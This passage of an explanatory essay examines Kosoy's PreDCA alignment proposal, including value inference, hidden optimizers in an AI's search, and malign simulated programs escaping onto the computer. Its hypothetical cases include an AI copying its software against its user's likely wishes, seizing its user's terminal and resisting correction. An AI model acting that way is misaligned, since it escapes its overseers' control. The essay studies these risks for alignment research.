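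- Use rewards that depend on how the environment would respond to the agent from then on, which she calls instrumental rewards.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can actually reach. She warned that this might not be enough for superimitation.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. She didn't know how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

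The last repair would use what the engineer would do if she somehow found herself at the roulette table. But real people have finite scores, so the repair doesn't yet apply to her.

Another counterexample undermines the first repair. An agent has two buttons and sees a light that is either green or red. Its utility depends only on k, the number of times the light is green before it first turns red:

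| Green lights before the first red | 1 − 2^(−k) | 1 − 3^(−k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| The light is always green | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability 3/4 to a world in which the left button keeps the light green and the right button turns it red. Always pressing left is then optimal for both functions. They aren't locally equivalent, because near the history in which the light stays green forever, α would have to equal (3/2)^k for every large k at once.

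This matters if an AI inherits one of these functions and gets options that the original agent never had. To extend the commenter's example, suppose the AI can either guarantee exactly two green lights or take a gamble with a 60% chance of green forever and a 40% chance of only one green light. The gamble is worth 0.80 and the guarantee 0.75 under the first function, so the AI gambles. Under the second, they are worth 0.87 and 0.89, so it takes the guarantee. The original agent's habit of pressing left doesn't show which choice it would have wanted.

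The commenter noted that always pressing left is a very simple policy with a low score, whereas the conjecture was meant for agents with extremely high scores. The commenter suspected that the same problem would arise for these high-scoring agents but found it hard to construct an example. In the article's note on the conjecture, Kosoy allows that other versions might be true.

### Separating wishes from beliefs

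The uniqueness conjecture assumes that the AI already knows the agent's prior. If the AI has to infer the agent's beliefs and wishes together, a change in the inferred beliefs can be offset by a change in the inferred wishes.

In an invented example, the engineer always carries an umbrella, though carrying it has a disutility of 5. She might believe that the chance of rain is 10% and hate getting wet (a disutility of 90), or believe that the chance is 90% and barely mind (a disutility of 10). Either way, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected disutility of 9, which is more than 5, so she takes it.

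Kosoy notes that some ways of redefining the prior and the utility function together give an equivalent decision problem, and suggests that the AI try to recover only their product. That would be enough if the AI always used the two together, but in the simplest version of PreDCA, it combines the user's utility function with its own prior. If it puts the chance of rain at 30%, the expected loss is 27 on the first account of the user and 3 on the second, so it would bring the umbrella in the first case and leave it behind in the second. ADAM helps somewhat because it favors shorter combinations of beliefs and goals, but the shorter one may not be the true one.

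### Doing better than the person

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, usually aim to match the person they observe, or to beat them only by being less erratic. Superimitation is meant to do much better than the person. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the AI can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only when the agent's score is extremely high, and such an agent already acts almost optimally, which leaves little room for improvement. A less capable agent leaves more room, but mistakes about its goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully.

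The AI therefore needs an advantage that doesn't depend on the user being irrational. Kosoy considers giving it more actions and observations than the user has. One way to do this is to translate the user's utility function so that it applies to the AI's own experiences. If the engineer wants to enjoy a concert, the AI might then arrange for its own sensors to receive one, which isn't what she wanted. Another way is for the AI to act alongside her and optimize what she observes, but it could then become an experience machine that feeds her pleasant illusions. Kosoy hopes a theory in which values apply to the world itself, and not just to observations, would solve both problems.

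She still finds this kind of advantage disappointing, because a superhuman AI should also be better at thinking. She prefers to give the AI better computing hardware, so that it can run computations faster than the user, or run some that the user can't. The mathematics would probably concern what happens as both gain the ability to run every computation, with the AI gaining it sooner.

An invented chess example shows how this might resolve the difficulty. The engineer plays badly, but the longer she thinks, the more her moves tend towards winning. The AI could infer from this change that she wants to win, then use its greater computing power to find better moves. This requires her choices to converge on a single goal as she thinks longer, which is plausible in chess but less obvious for someone deciding whether to have children, who might change her mind several times and never settle.

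### Choosing among the remaining candidates

Kosoy acknowledged in 2022 that a finite g probably leaves the utility function somewhat ambiguous. She thought the AI could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily, or maybe by a risk-averse method, and that fully specifying how to reconstruct the utility function would need much more research.

An arbitrary choice between the leading candidate utility functions is harmless if they all rank similar actions highest. In ordinary life they probably would, since each has to explain the same behaviour. They are more likely to differ over the options open to a powerful AI, because nobody has faced those options before.

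Suppose three candidates fit the engineer's policy equally well. On the first, she just wants a long life. On the second, she wants a long life in which she makes her own choices. On the third, she mostly wants people to leave nature alone. The AI has three plans (all figures invented):

| Plan | Long life | Long life and free choice | Leave nature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine her somewhere safe | 100 | 0 | 0 |
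| Offer her a new medicine | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An AI that picks a candidate arbitrarily has a one-in-three chance of confining her. A risk-averse AI could choose the plan with the best worst case. With only the first two candidates, it would offer the medicine, which is a good result. Adding the third lowers the medicine's worst case to 40, so the AI does nothing. The more candidates the AI considers, the more likely any useful plan is to score badly under at least one of them.

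The cautious rule also depends on a choice of scale. Tripling every number in the last column wouldn't change the preferences the third candidate represents, but the worst case for the medicine would rise to 80 and the AI would offer it after all. An average weighted by the 2022 probabilities would reduce the influence of far-fetched candidates, but it also needs a common scale.

Caution still looks much safer than an arbitrary choice, because the AI's mistakes may be irreversible. How useful a cautious AI would be depends on how many serious candidates remain, and nobody has estimated that for a human.

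### Whether simplicity can separate values from biases

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) raise a more fundamental objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which contains the person's values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains the biases. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

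Many combinations of planner and reward function fit the same policy. The engineer might be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does. She might have the opposite reward function and be perfectly *anti*-rational, always choosing the worst action by her own values. Or she might value nothing and have a planner that produces her behaviour regardless.

Preferring the shortest combination doesn't help. Any combination that fits determines the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three absurd combinations are hardly any longer than the policy, so they are nearly as short as possible. If the policy takes 500 bits, each of them might take 505. The true combination has to specify how her behaviour divides into values and biases, so it may well be longer than the absurd ones.

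*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes them as concluding that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible. Kosoy argues the opposite, and her score excludes all three absurd explanations. It subtracts the length of the goal from the length of the shortest policy that serves that goal as well as the policy being scored, rather than looking for the shortest total description. In the table for the 500-bit policy, the copied goal and the goal that anything satisfies score about zero, and a reversed goal scores below zero.

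This works because the score is based on the assumption that people are generally good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that some such assumption was necessary and that observation alone couldn't provide it. Her method is therefore compatible with their theorem. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a simple, general assumption is enough.

The theorem still applies when the AI uses the person's program instead of a record of her acts, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the whole policy is known, including responses to situations that never arise. Counting inner speech as part of the policy, as Kosoy suggests, does give the AI more information. If the engineer tells herself not to have a cigarette and then has one, the AI would know about both, which is useful evidence that smoking is a lapse. But if we treat her silent thoughts as outputs,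 the same three absurd explanations fit the longer list of outputs. (This is an inference from the theorem.) The AI still needs an assumption about how thoughts relate to values.

The assumption in Kosoy's score may also fail to separate a regular weakness from a value. Suppose the engineer reliably smokes when she is stressed:

| Goal | Length of the goal | Shortest policy that serves it as well as hers | Score |
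|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 40 | 300 | 260 |
| Stay healthy, but smoke when stressed | 55 | 330 | 275 |

Mentioning the cigarettes costs 15 bits and explains another 30, so the second goal wins by 15 bits. By the 2022 formula it is about 33,000 times as probable. An AI serving this goal would make sure that she always had cigarettes. Soto's summary of PreDCA expected simplicity to favour people's real values, on the grounds that a utility function that includes their biases is more complex. That is true only of biases that take more bits to describe than they explain. (The table and the comparison are inferences from the formula.)

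Kosoy partly answers this in her discussion of irrationality. She observes that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it makes them act differently unless the mistake is too small to bother with. She takes this as a sign that such behaviour comes from limited information or computing power, from errors that would disappear with more learning, or from noise that isn't part of the person's thinking. The engineer's policy includes what she would do after reading about addiction. If she would sign up for a course to stop smoking, a goal that includes cigarettes also has to fit that choice, and it may no longer rank above the alternatives.

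This should work for biases that people would give up once they understood them, but it works less well for biases they would defend, such as a prejudice that no argument would change. The AI might then treat the prejudice as a value, and it isn't clear that this would be a mistake by the engineer's own standards.

### Whether people have utility functions at all

Everything so far assumes that the engineer has a utility function to find. Critics object that people are inconsistent, irrational, or not agents in the relevant sense. Experiments in behavioural economics seem to support these objections.

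Kosoy finds the objection deeply unconvincing. She suspects that much of the experimental research wouldn't replicate. She also argues that calling an AI "aligned", "good" or "safe" makes sense only in a model in which people have more or less well-defined values, and that deciding which AI to build makes sense only if we can choose rationally in light of those values. On her view, someone who denies that people have values can't complain that an AI fails to serve them.

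She doesn't claim that the model is exact. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use without trouble even though no precise fact determines which particles belong to the sun.

The argument shows that we need some notion of human values. It doesn't show that this has to be a single utility function, which ranks every pair of outcomes and gives a rate of exchange between them. The engineer may be sure that she wants her children to be safe and her work to succeed, yet have no settled view about how much of one she would give up for the other. We could still call an AI bad for her if it harmed both. A partial ranking would be enough for many of the judgments that Kosoy says presuppose values. (This reply is an inference and not a published objection to PreDCA.)

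The comparison with the sun has a similar limit. Astronomers can ignore the fuzziness in what counts as the sun because reasonable definitions put its centre of mass in almost the same place. Reasonable versions of the engineer's utility function may favour similar actions in daily life but very different futures once an AI can bring those futures about.

Kosoy is open to departures from standard expected utility and uses some herself, including worst-case reasoning and Nash bargaining. But she thinks critics should offer a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. She considers theorems that derive utility functions from a few assumptions about rational choice to be evidence for the model but not proof. She gives more weight to the large body of successful theory built on expected utility.

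She replies to the idea that a person contains several agents by saying that they might cooperate well enough to act as one. This reply also covers preferences that shift over time. A standard example is hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future. Suppose the engineer divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since 100 is more than 110/2 = 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 ≈ 3.44 is more than 100/31 ≈ 3.23. After 30 days, she will change her mind and want the $100.

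If a user's present and future selves kept to a common plan, they would behave like one agent with one utility function. When someone breaks her resolutions, her selves are not keeping to a common plan. The AI would then have to decide whether the user's values are those of the self who makes the resolution or the self who breaks it. PreDCA takes her values from before the AI first influenced her, but this doesn't settle the choice, because both selves were already present then.

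Kosoy doesn't think philosophical argument can settle these questions. She prefers to study the model of a person as a single agent until researchers understand it well, and to move to a more complicated model only if this one is clearly inadequate. She would then check what the theory implies about the difficult cases and compare the results with cognitive science.

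## Imperfect search and guarantees not yet proved

Even if every definition in PreDCA is right, the AI still has to find the hypotheses it applies them to. There are far too many to check one by one, so a real AI would take shortcuts, such as refining a few promising ones and ignoring the rest. In 2022, Soto and several commenters worried that this search procedure could contain an optimizer with other goals, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimizer.

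### An optimizer inside the search

Soto at first thought PreDCA left little room for a hostile optimizer. The AI's hypotheses determine both its goal and its plan, so an optimizer would have to change those hypotheses to change the AI's behaviour. He concluded that such an optimizer could appear only as a simulation hypothesis or something similar, which PreDCA already tries to exclude.

A commenter asked about the later step in which the AI searches for the best policy. Soto answered that shortcuts in this search would make the AI less capable but not misaligned, because its plan would be the best one plus random noise in all directions. The commenter replied that the errors needn't be random, because a search keeps whatever does well under its selection rule. Parts of the procedure may therefore persist because they are good at persisting.

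Soto accepted this and saw that it also applies to how the AI updates its hypotheses. When he raised the problem with Kosoy, he granted that an exhaustive search is too simple a program to hide an optimizer, but a complicated shortcut could hide one. That optimizer could favour hypotheses that misdescribe the user slightly, in just the way that changes what the AI does.

In a hypothetical case, two models of the engineer fit the evidence. In the first, she would refuse to let the AI copy its search software onto other computers, and in the second she would agree. The first is simpler and should get 90% of the weight. Copying is worth 10 if she would agree and −20 if she would refuse.

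| Models the search reports | Expected value of copying | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at 90% and 10% | 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −17 | doesn't copy the software |
| Only the second | 10 | copies the software |

A search procedure that leaves out the first model ends up being copied. PreDCA's filters don't catch the error because the AI still has exactly one user, the right one, and neither hypothesis contains a simulator.

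### Whether PreDCA only moves the problem

Soto objected more broadly that PreDCA might have moved the dangerous search from programs to hypotheses. Without PreDCA, designers must find a safe program among an enormous number of possible programs. PreDCA fixes the AI's overall structure, but the AI's hypotheses still determine its actions, so the space of hypotheses may be just as large. A good shortcut would make that search smaller, but designers would first have to find it among all the possible shortcuts. Soto speculated that an argument like this might show that no watertight solution exists for agents of unlimited capability.

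A search can be large without being dangerous. Twenty names can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, yet programmers can prove that a sorting program always finds the alphabetical one, because "alphabetical" has an exact definition and they can show that the program's steps lead to it. PreDCA would need a similarly exact definition of "the correct hypothesis" and a proof that its search finds it.

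Another commenter objected that PreDCA seemed to assume researchers would later have an ideal learning theory with provable guarantees, and that it then solved only the remaining problem of simulation hypotheses, which are a problem for even a perfect learner. The commenter therefore thought it was misleading to present PreDCA as a solution to inner alignment. Soto also found the solution underwhelming as stated. He thought Kosoy might have a clearer picture of the missing piece than she had published, but that until she published it, people should be suspicious of the optimism.

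The commenter described the proposal fairly. The remaining problem is real, since even an AI that learned perfectly from its evidence could fall for an acausal attack. But solving that problem wouldn't make an imperfect learner safe.

### The promise of convergence

Kosoy replied that the AI would run an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, mathematically to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than rely on increasingly complex heuristics. She compared this to known results about support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data, and about reinforcement learning in small Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states, where the agent's actions affect the probabilities of moving between them.

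In reinforcement learning, such guarantees usually take the form of a regret bound. If V* is the best achievable average reward per step, the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·V* − E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ].

Suppose someone proves that the regret after T steps is never more than √T. After a million steps, the agent would have lost at most 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per step. An optimizer hidden in the algorithm couldn't cause a larger loss, whatever its goals, so nobody would have to find it. This would be a strong answer to Soto, but the known guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold for PreDCA.

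One condition is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example similar to an agent choosing between two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right door leads to no reward. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. After T steps, an agent that goes left has no regret in the first world and a regret of T in the second. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both. No algorithm can have low regret in both worlds, because the agent learns which one it is in only after the door has locked.

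Another condition is realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. An AI can't hold a complete model of a world that contains both the AI and other agents that model the AI. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are meant to help because they can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

Computing time is a further obstacle. A world of 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states, so an algorithm that has to consider each state separately is useless even here. A world can also be slow to learn even if it is short to describe and nothing in it is irreversible. If a terminal gives a reward only for the right 40-bit password, finding the password by trial takes about 550 billion attempts on average. Kosoy wants to treat such a password as random information that a fair guarantee shouldn't require the agent to learn quickly.

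Kosoy doesn't rule out deep learning. She told Soto she believes it has theoretical guarantees that nobody has yet worked out. Researchers would have to discover them and adapt the method, or find a different algorithm. She expected either to be difficult but was cautiously optimistic, partly because it is easier to look for an algorithm when researchers know exactly which property it needs.

Soto had expected the agreement conjecture only to make undesirable hypotheses rarer, which would still leave some for a hostile search procedure to exploit. Kosoy replied that she hopes a theorem will exclude them completely. Soto accepted this and said he had overlooked the role of mathematical guarantees in the proposal.

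An agreement theorem would cover what ideal agents conclude, and a convergence theorem would cover how close a real algorithm gets to those conclusions, but the two guarantees would still have to fit together. This point and the numbers below are an inference, not part of the exchange. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 150 with probability 1%, for an expected value of −0.51. A search whose probabilities are accurate to within one percentage point might put the probability of the loss at zero, and the AI would then take the action. The convergence theorem would have to limit both the size of the AI's remaining errors and the harm they do.

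### Programs that attack the computer

An optimizer might also bypass the AI's hypotheses by hacking the computer through one of the programs the AI runs to help it think. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that is certain running a computation never has side effects. This AI might simulate a malign agent, which then escapes. Kosoy calls such an agent a non-Cartesian daemon.

Her answer separates a core computing unit from the "envelope", the surrounding computer on which the AI runs other programs. If the core is too weak to mount an attack alone, an attack can only happen as a harmful side effect of running a program on the envelope. The AI can have beliefs about such side effects, and designers would give it a prior on which, for example, the vast majority of programs don't hack the computer. The AI must not be so cautious about side effects that it can't experiment, or so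 confident that it will run any program. Kosoy expects that better security engineering will make this balance easier to find.

Suppose each program the AI runs is worth 1 and a successful attack loses a million. If the AI's prior gives each program a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking, the expected loss is 1,000 per program and the AI runs nothing. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is 0.001, so the AI runs programs freely, with about a 1% chance of an attack in ten million runs.

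That figure describes typical programs, but the AI doesn't choose programs at random. If its search favours dangerous ones by a factor of 100,000, the same ten million runs would include about a thousand attacks. This defence therefore depends on the search too, because the prior has to be right about the programs the search selects. (The numbers and this objection are inferences.) Kosoy suggests partly randomizing the code the AI runs, which could make attacks that rely on precise details less reliable. She also acknowledges that shaping the prior this way may make the AI less capable.

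She has since sketched a design with three parts. During training, a Learner runs computational experiments on a Simulator and then writes a program for a Controller. During deployment, the Controller runs that program and interacts with the outside world. The Learner learns mathematical facts that help it plan well under a fixed prior about the physical world. It doesn't learn physics by trial and error, which traps can make impossible.

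The learning condition for this design deliberately ignores the side effects of the Simulator's computations, because an agent that took them into account couldn't experiment freely. Kosoy argues that the risk is limited because nothing in the system receives outside observations during training, so nothing in it is likely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the Learner may simulate how policies would play out under its prior about the physical world, and those simulations could include computers on which to practise attacks, though this is again an inference. The sketch sets out what a good learning algorithm should achieve but includes no proof that any algorithm achieves it.

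### What the cryptography comparison needs

How far Kosoy's comparison with cryptography supports PreDCA depends on how cryptographers defend against attacks they haven't listed.

To prove that an encryption scheme is secure, cryptographers define a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than chance. The proof shows how to use any successful attacker to quickly solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard.

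| Part of the proof | Encryption | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | guessing the message noticeably better than chance | making the AI act against the user's values, as judged by the user's beliefs; not yet formal |
| What the attacker can do | limited computing time and specified access to the system | unlimited computing for a simulator; unspecified powers for an optimizer in the search |
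| What the proof assumes | a particular problem is hard | similar priors, shared evidence and a user who reasons as a physicalist |
| How the assumption rules out attacks | a successful attacker would solve the hard problem | no proof yet |

The comparison with cryptography refutes the idea that a vast space of attacks makes defence impossible, but it gives much less reason to expect that a defence exists for PreDCA. Cryptographers choose their scheme so that a proof will work, and anyone can test the assumption that a problem is hard by trying to solve it. PreDCA's designers can choose the AI's algorithm and prior, but they can't design the user to make a proof work.

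Hardness could even count against PreDCA. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions research that links one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to the difficulty of finding short programs that produce given data within a time limit. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions. An AI that looks for short explanations of its observations faces a related task, so the conditions that make encryption possible may also make its search hard in general. (The application to PreDCA is an inference.)

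Kosoy accepts that a proof is only as good as its assumptions. She points out that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She still thinks a proof is valuable because it replaces a long series of doubtful steps with a clear set of assumptions to check.

### From an informal model to a working system

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts work on the general theory of agents ahead of work on PreDCA itself. Kosoy wants fairly good solutions to five problems: limited computing power, learning guarantees, values that concern more than observations, the Cartesian viewpoint, and recognizing agents and their goals. PreDCA, which is still in the first of three phases, would meanwhile develop as follows:

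1. **Informal model.** The ideas gradually become precise enough to formalize at least some of them.
2. **Toy model.** Researchers gradually relax the unrealistic assumptions of the first rigorous version. At first, the AI might only have to be computable, or not even that. Next, its memory could grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of a hypothesis, or its running time no faster than a polynomial in the number of states. Finally, its running time would have to be polynomial in the length of a hypothesis.
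3. **Realistic or semi-realistic model.** Someone could conceivably build the AI, at least in a utopian case such as a halt to all other work on AI capabilities and a century to prepare.

The objection about imperfect search bears mainly on the last steps of the toy phase. A model with unlimited computing can weigh every hypothesis, so a proof of alignment for that model wouldn't show that a faster algorithm is free of hidden optimizers. (This inference gives a reason not to read too much into an early theorem.)

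Researchers would also have to answer questions from outside computer science that affect the design or its guarantees. Engineers could then formally verify the guarantees in the code that runs, build something only loosely based on the model and argue that the differences don't matter, or do something in between. Soto's objection would apply again to the loosely based system, because a convergence theorem for one algorithm doesn't automatically cover a similar one.

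### What the 2025 and 2026 results supply

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses incomplete hypotheses. In their framework, a model assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions instead of just one. One type of model recommends an action in each state and gives a lower bound on the expected reward plus a score for the next state. It predicts nothing about the other actions. The paper's regret bounds show that learning guarantees can hold even when hypotheses are incomplete in this way, as PreDCA requires. But the paper generalizes a theory of episodic learning, in which the agent gets a fresh start after each episode, so it doesn't solve the problem of actions that can't be undone.

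Kosoy's 2026 work addresses computing time in the simpler setting of predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that favours simple programs, has excellent guarantees, but no computer can run it. Deep learning can be run and predicts well, but it lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes. Kosoy wants efficient algorithms with such limits for rich classes of sequences, using measures of complexity that could be practical substitutes for description complexity.

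*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) begins with highly repetitive sequences. One of its measures is the size of the smallest automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, that can compute any symbol from the digits of its position. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, needs only two states, because each symbol depends on whether its position, counted from zero and written in binary, has an odd or even number of 1s.

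*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces a more expressive measure, based on the smallest set of equations that determines the sequence. Each equation either fixes one symbol or makes two evenly spaced subsequences equal. If m is the size of this set and n the length of the sequence, Kosoy's algorithm makes at most O(m log n) mistakes and runs in polynomial time, but she found no useful limit on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) obtains limits on both mistakes and memory by using a less expressive measure. She leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

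These algorithms give a small but real example of the kind of answer Kosoy gave Soto. The limit on mistakes holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary designed, and nobody has to inspect the possible sequences. But the algorithms only predict, without taking actions, identifying a user or having a theory of which computations are running. Their guarantees also count every mistake equally. For m = 10 and n = 1,000,000, m log₂ n is about 200, so even with a modest constant the algorithm is right more than 99.9% of the time, but an acausal attacker may need only one of the remaining mistakes.

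AI models wrote most of the third article's technical sections from Kosoy's notes, correcting minor errors and filling in some details. If AI can increasingly supply proofs, the harder part of PreDCA may be deciding exactly what to prove.

### Who can check the assumptions

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 essay, doubts that anyone can safely write down an AI's intended relationship to its user before training. If designers define the user as whoever controls a certain terminal, the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. The AI could learn the relationship instead, but it may need to be competent already to do so, and a competent AI can interfere with attempts to correct it. The essay acknowledges that COSI, the latest version of PreDCA, makes very different assumptions from other attempts, but argues that very few people understand those assumptions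 well enough to question them. It expresses hope that Kosoy and Appel won't unilaterally decide they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

The group is certainly small. Kosoy's undated application for money to hire a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her and Appel as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Outsiders have found mistakes. For example, a commenter's questions led Kosoy to abandon her uniqueness conjecture. But much of PreDCA has not yet been stated as exactly as that conjecture was.

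Kosoy's conditions for building a superintelligence on COSI or a successor come from her reply to the essay. She wrote it on behalf of herself and CORAL, noting that Appel might have his own view. In full, there are four conditions:

1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Researchers have extensively validated the assumptions in theory. They have reduced them as far as possible to a simple, intuitive core, studied their implications in detail and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
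3. Researchers have also validated the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and examining them with interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
4. Waiting for even stronger validation is infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She welcomed thoughtful criticism and said the group would vocally support a global moratorium that also applied to them. Without one, they don't commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she expects will never come.

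As Kosoy lists them, all four conditions have to hold, so a race with other projects wouldn't excuse the group from validating the assumptions. She doesn't say what the group would do if a rival were about to finish before the group had met the first three conditions. She also doesn't say who would judge whether the validation was sufficient, which was the essay's main concern.

The practical tests also have two limits, both inferred from the plan. A scaled-down model may search too little for a hidden optimizer to develop, so finding none wouldn't show that a larger system is safe. And if the interpretability tools come from the same theory as the AI, a mistake in the theory's definition of an agent could cause the AI to choose the wrong user and the tools to confirm that choice. Tools developed independently of the theory would be a better check.
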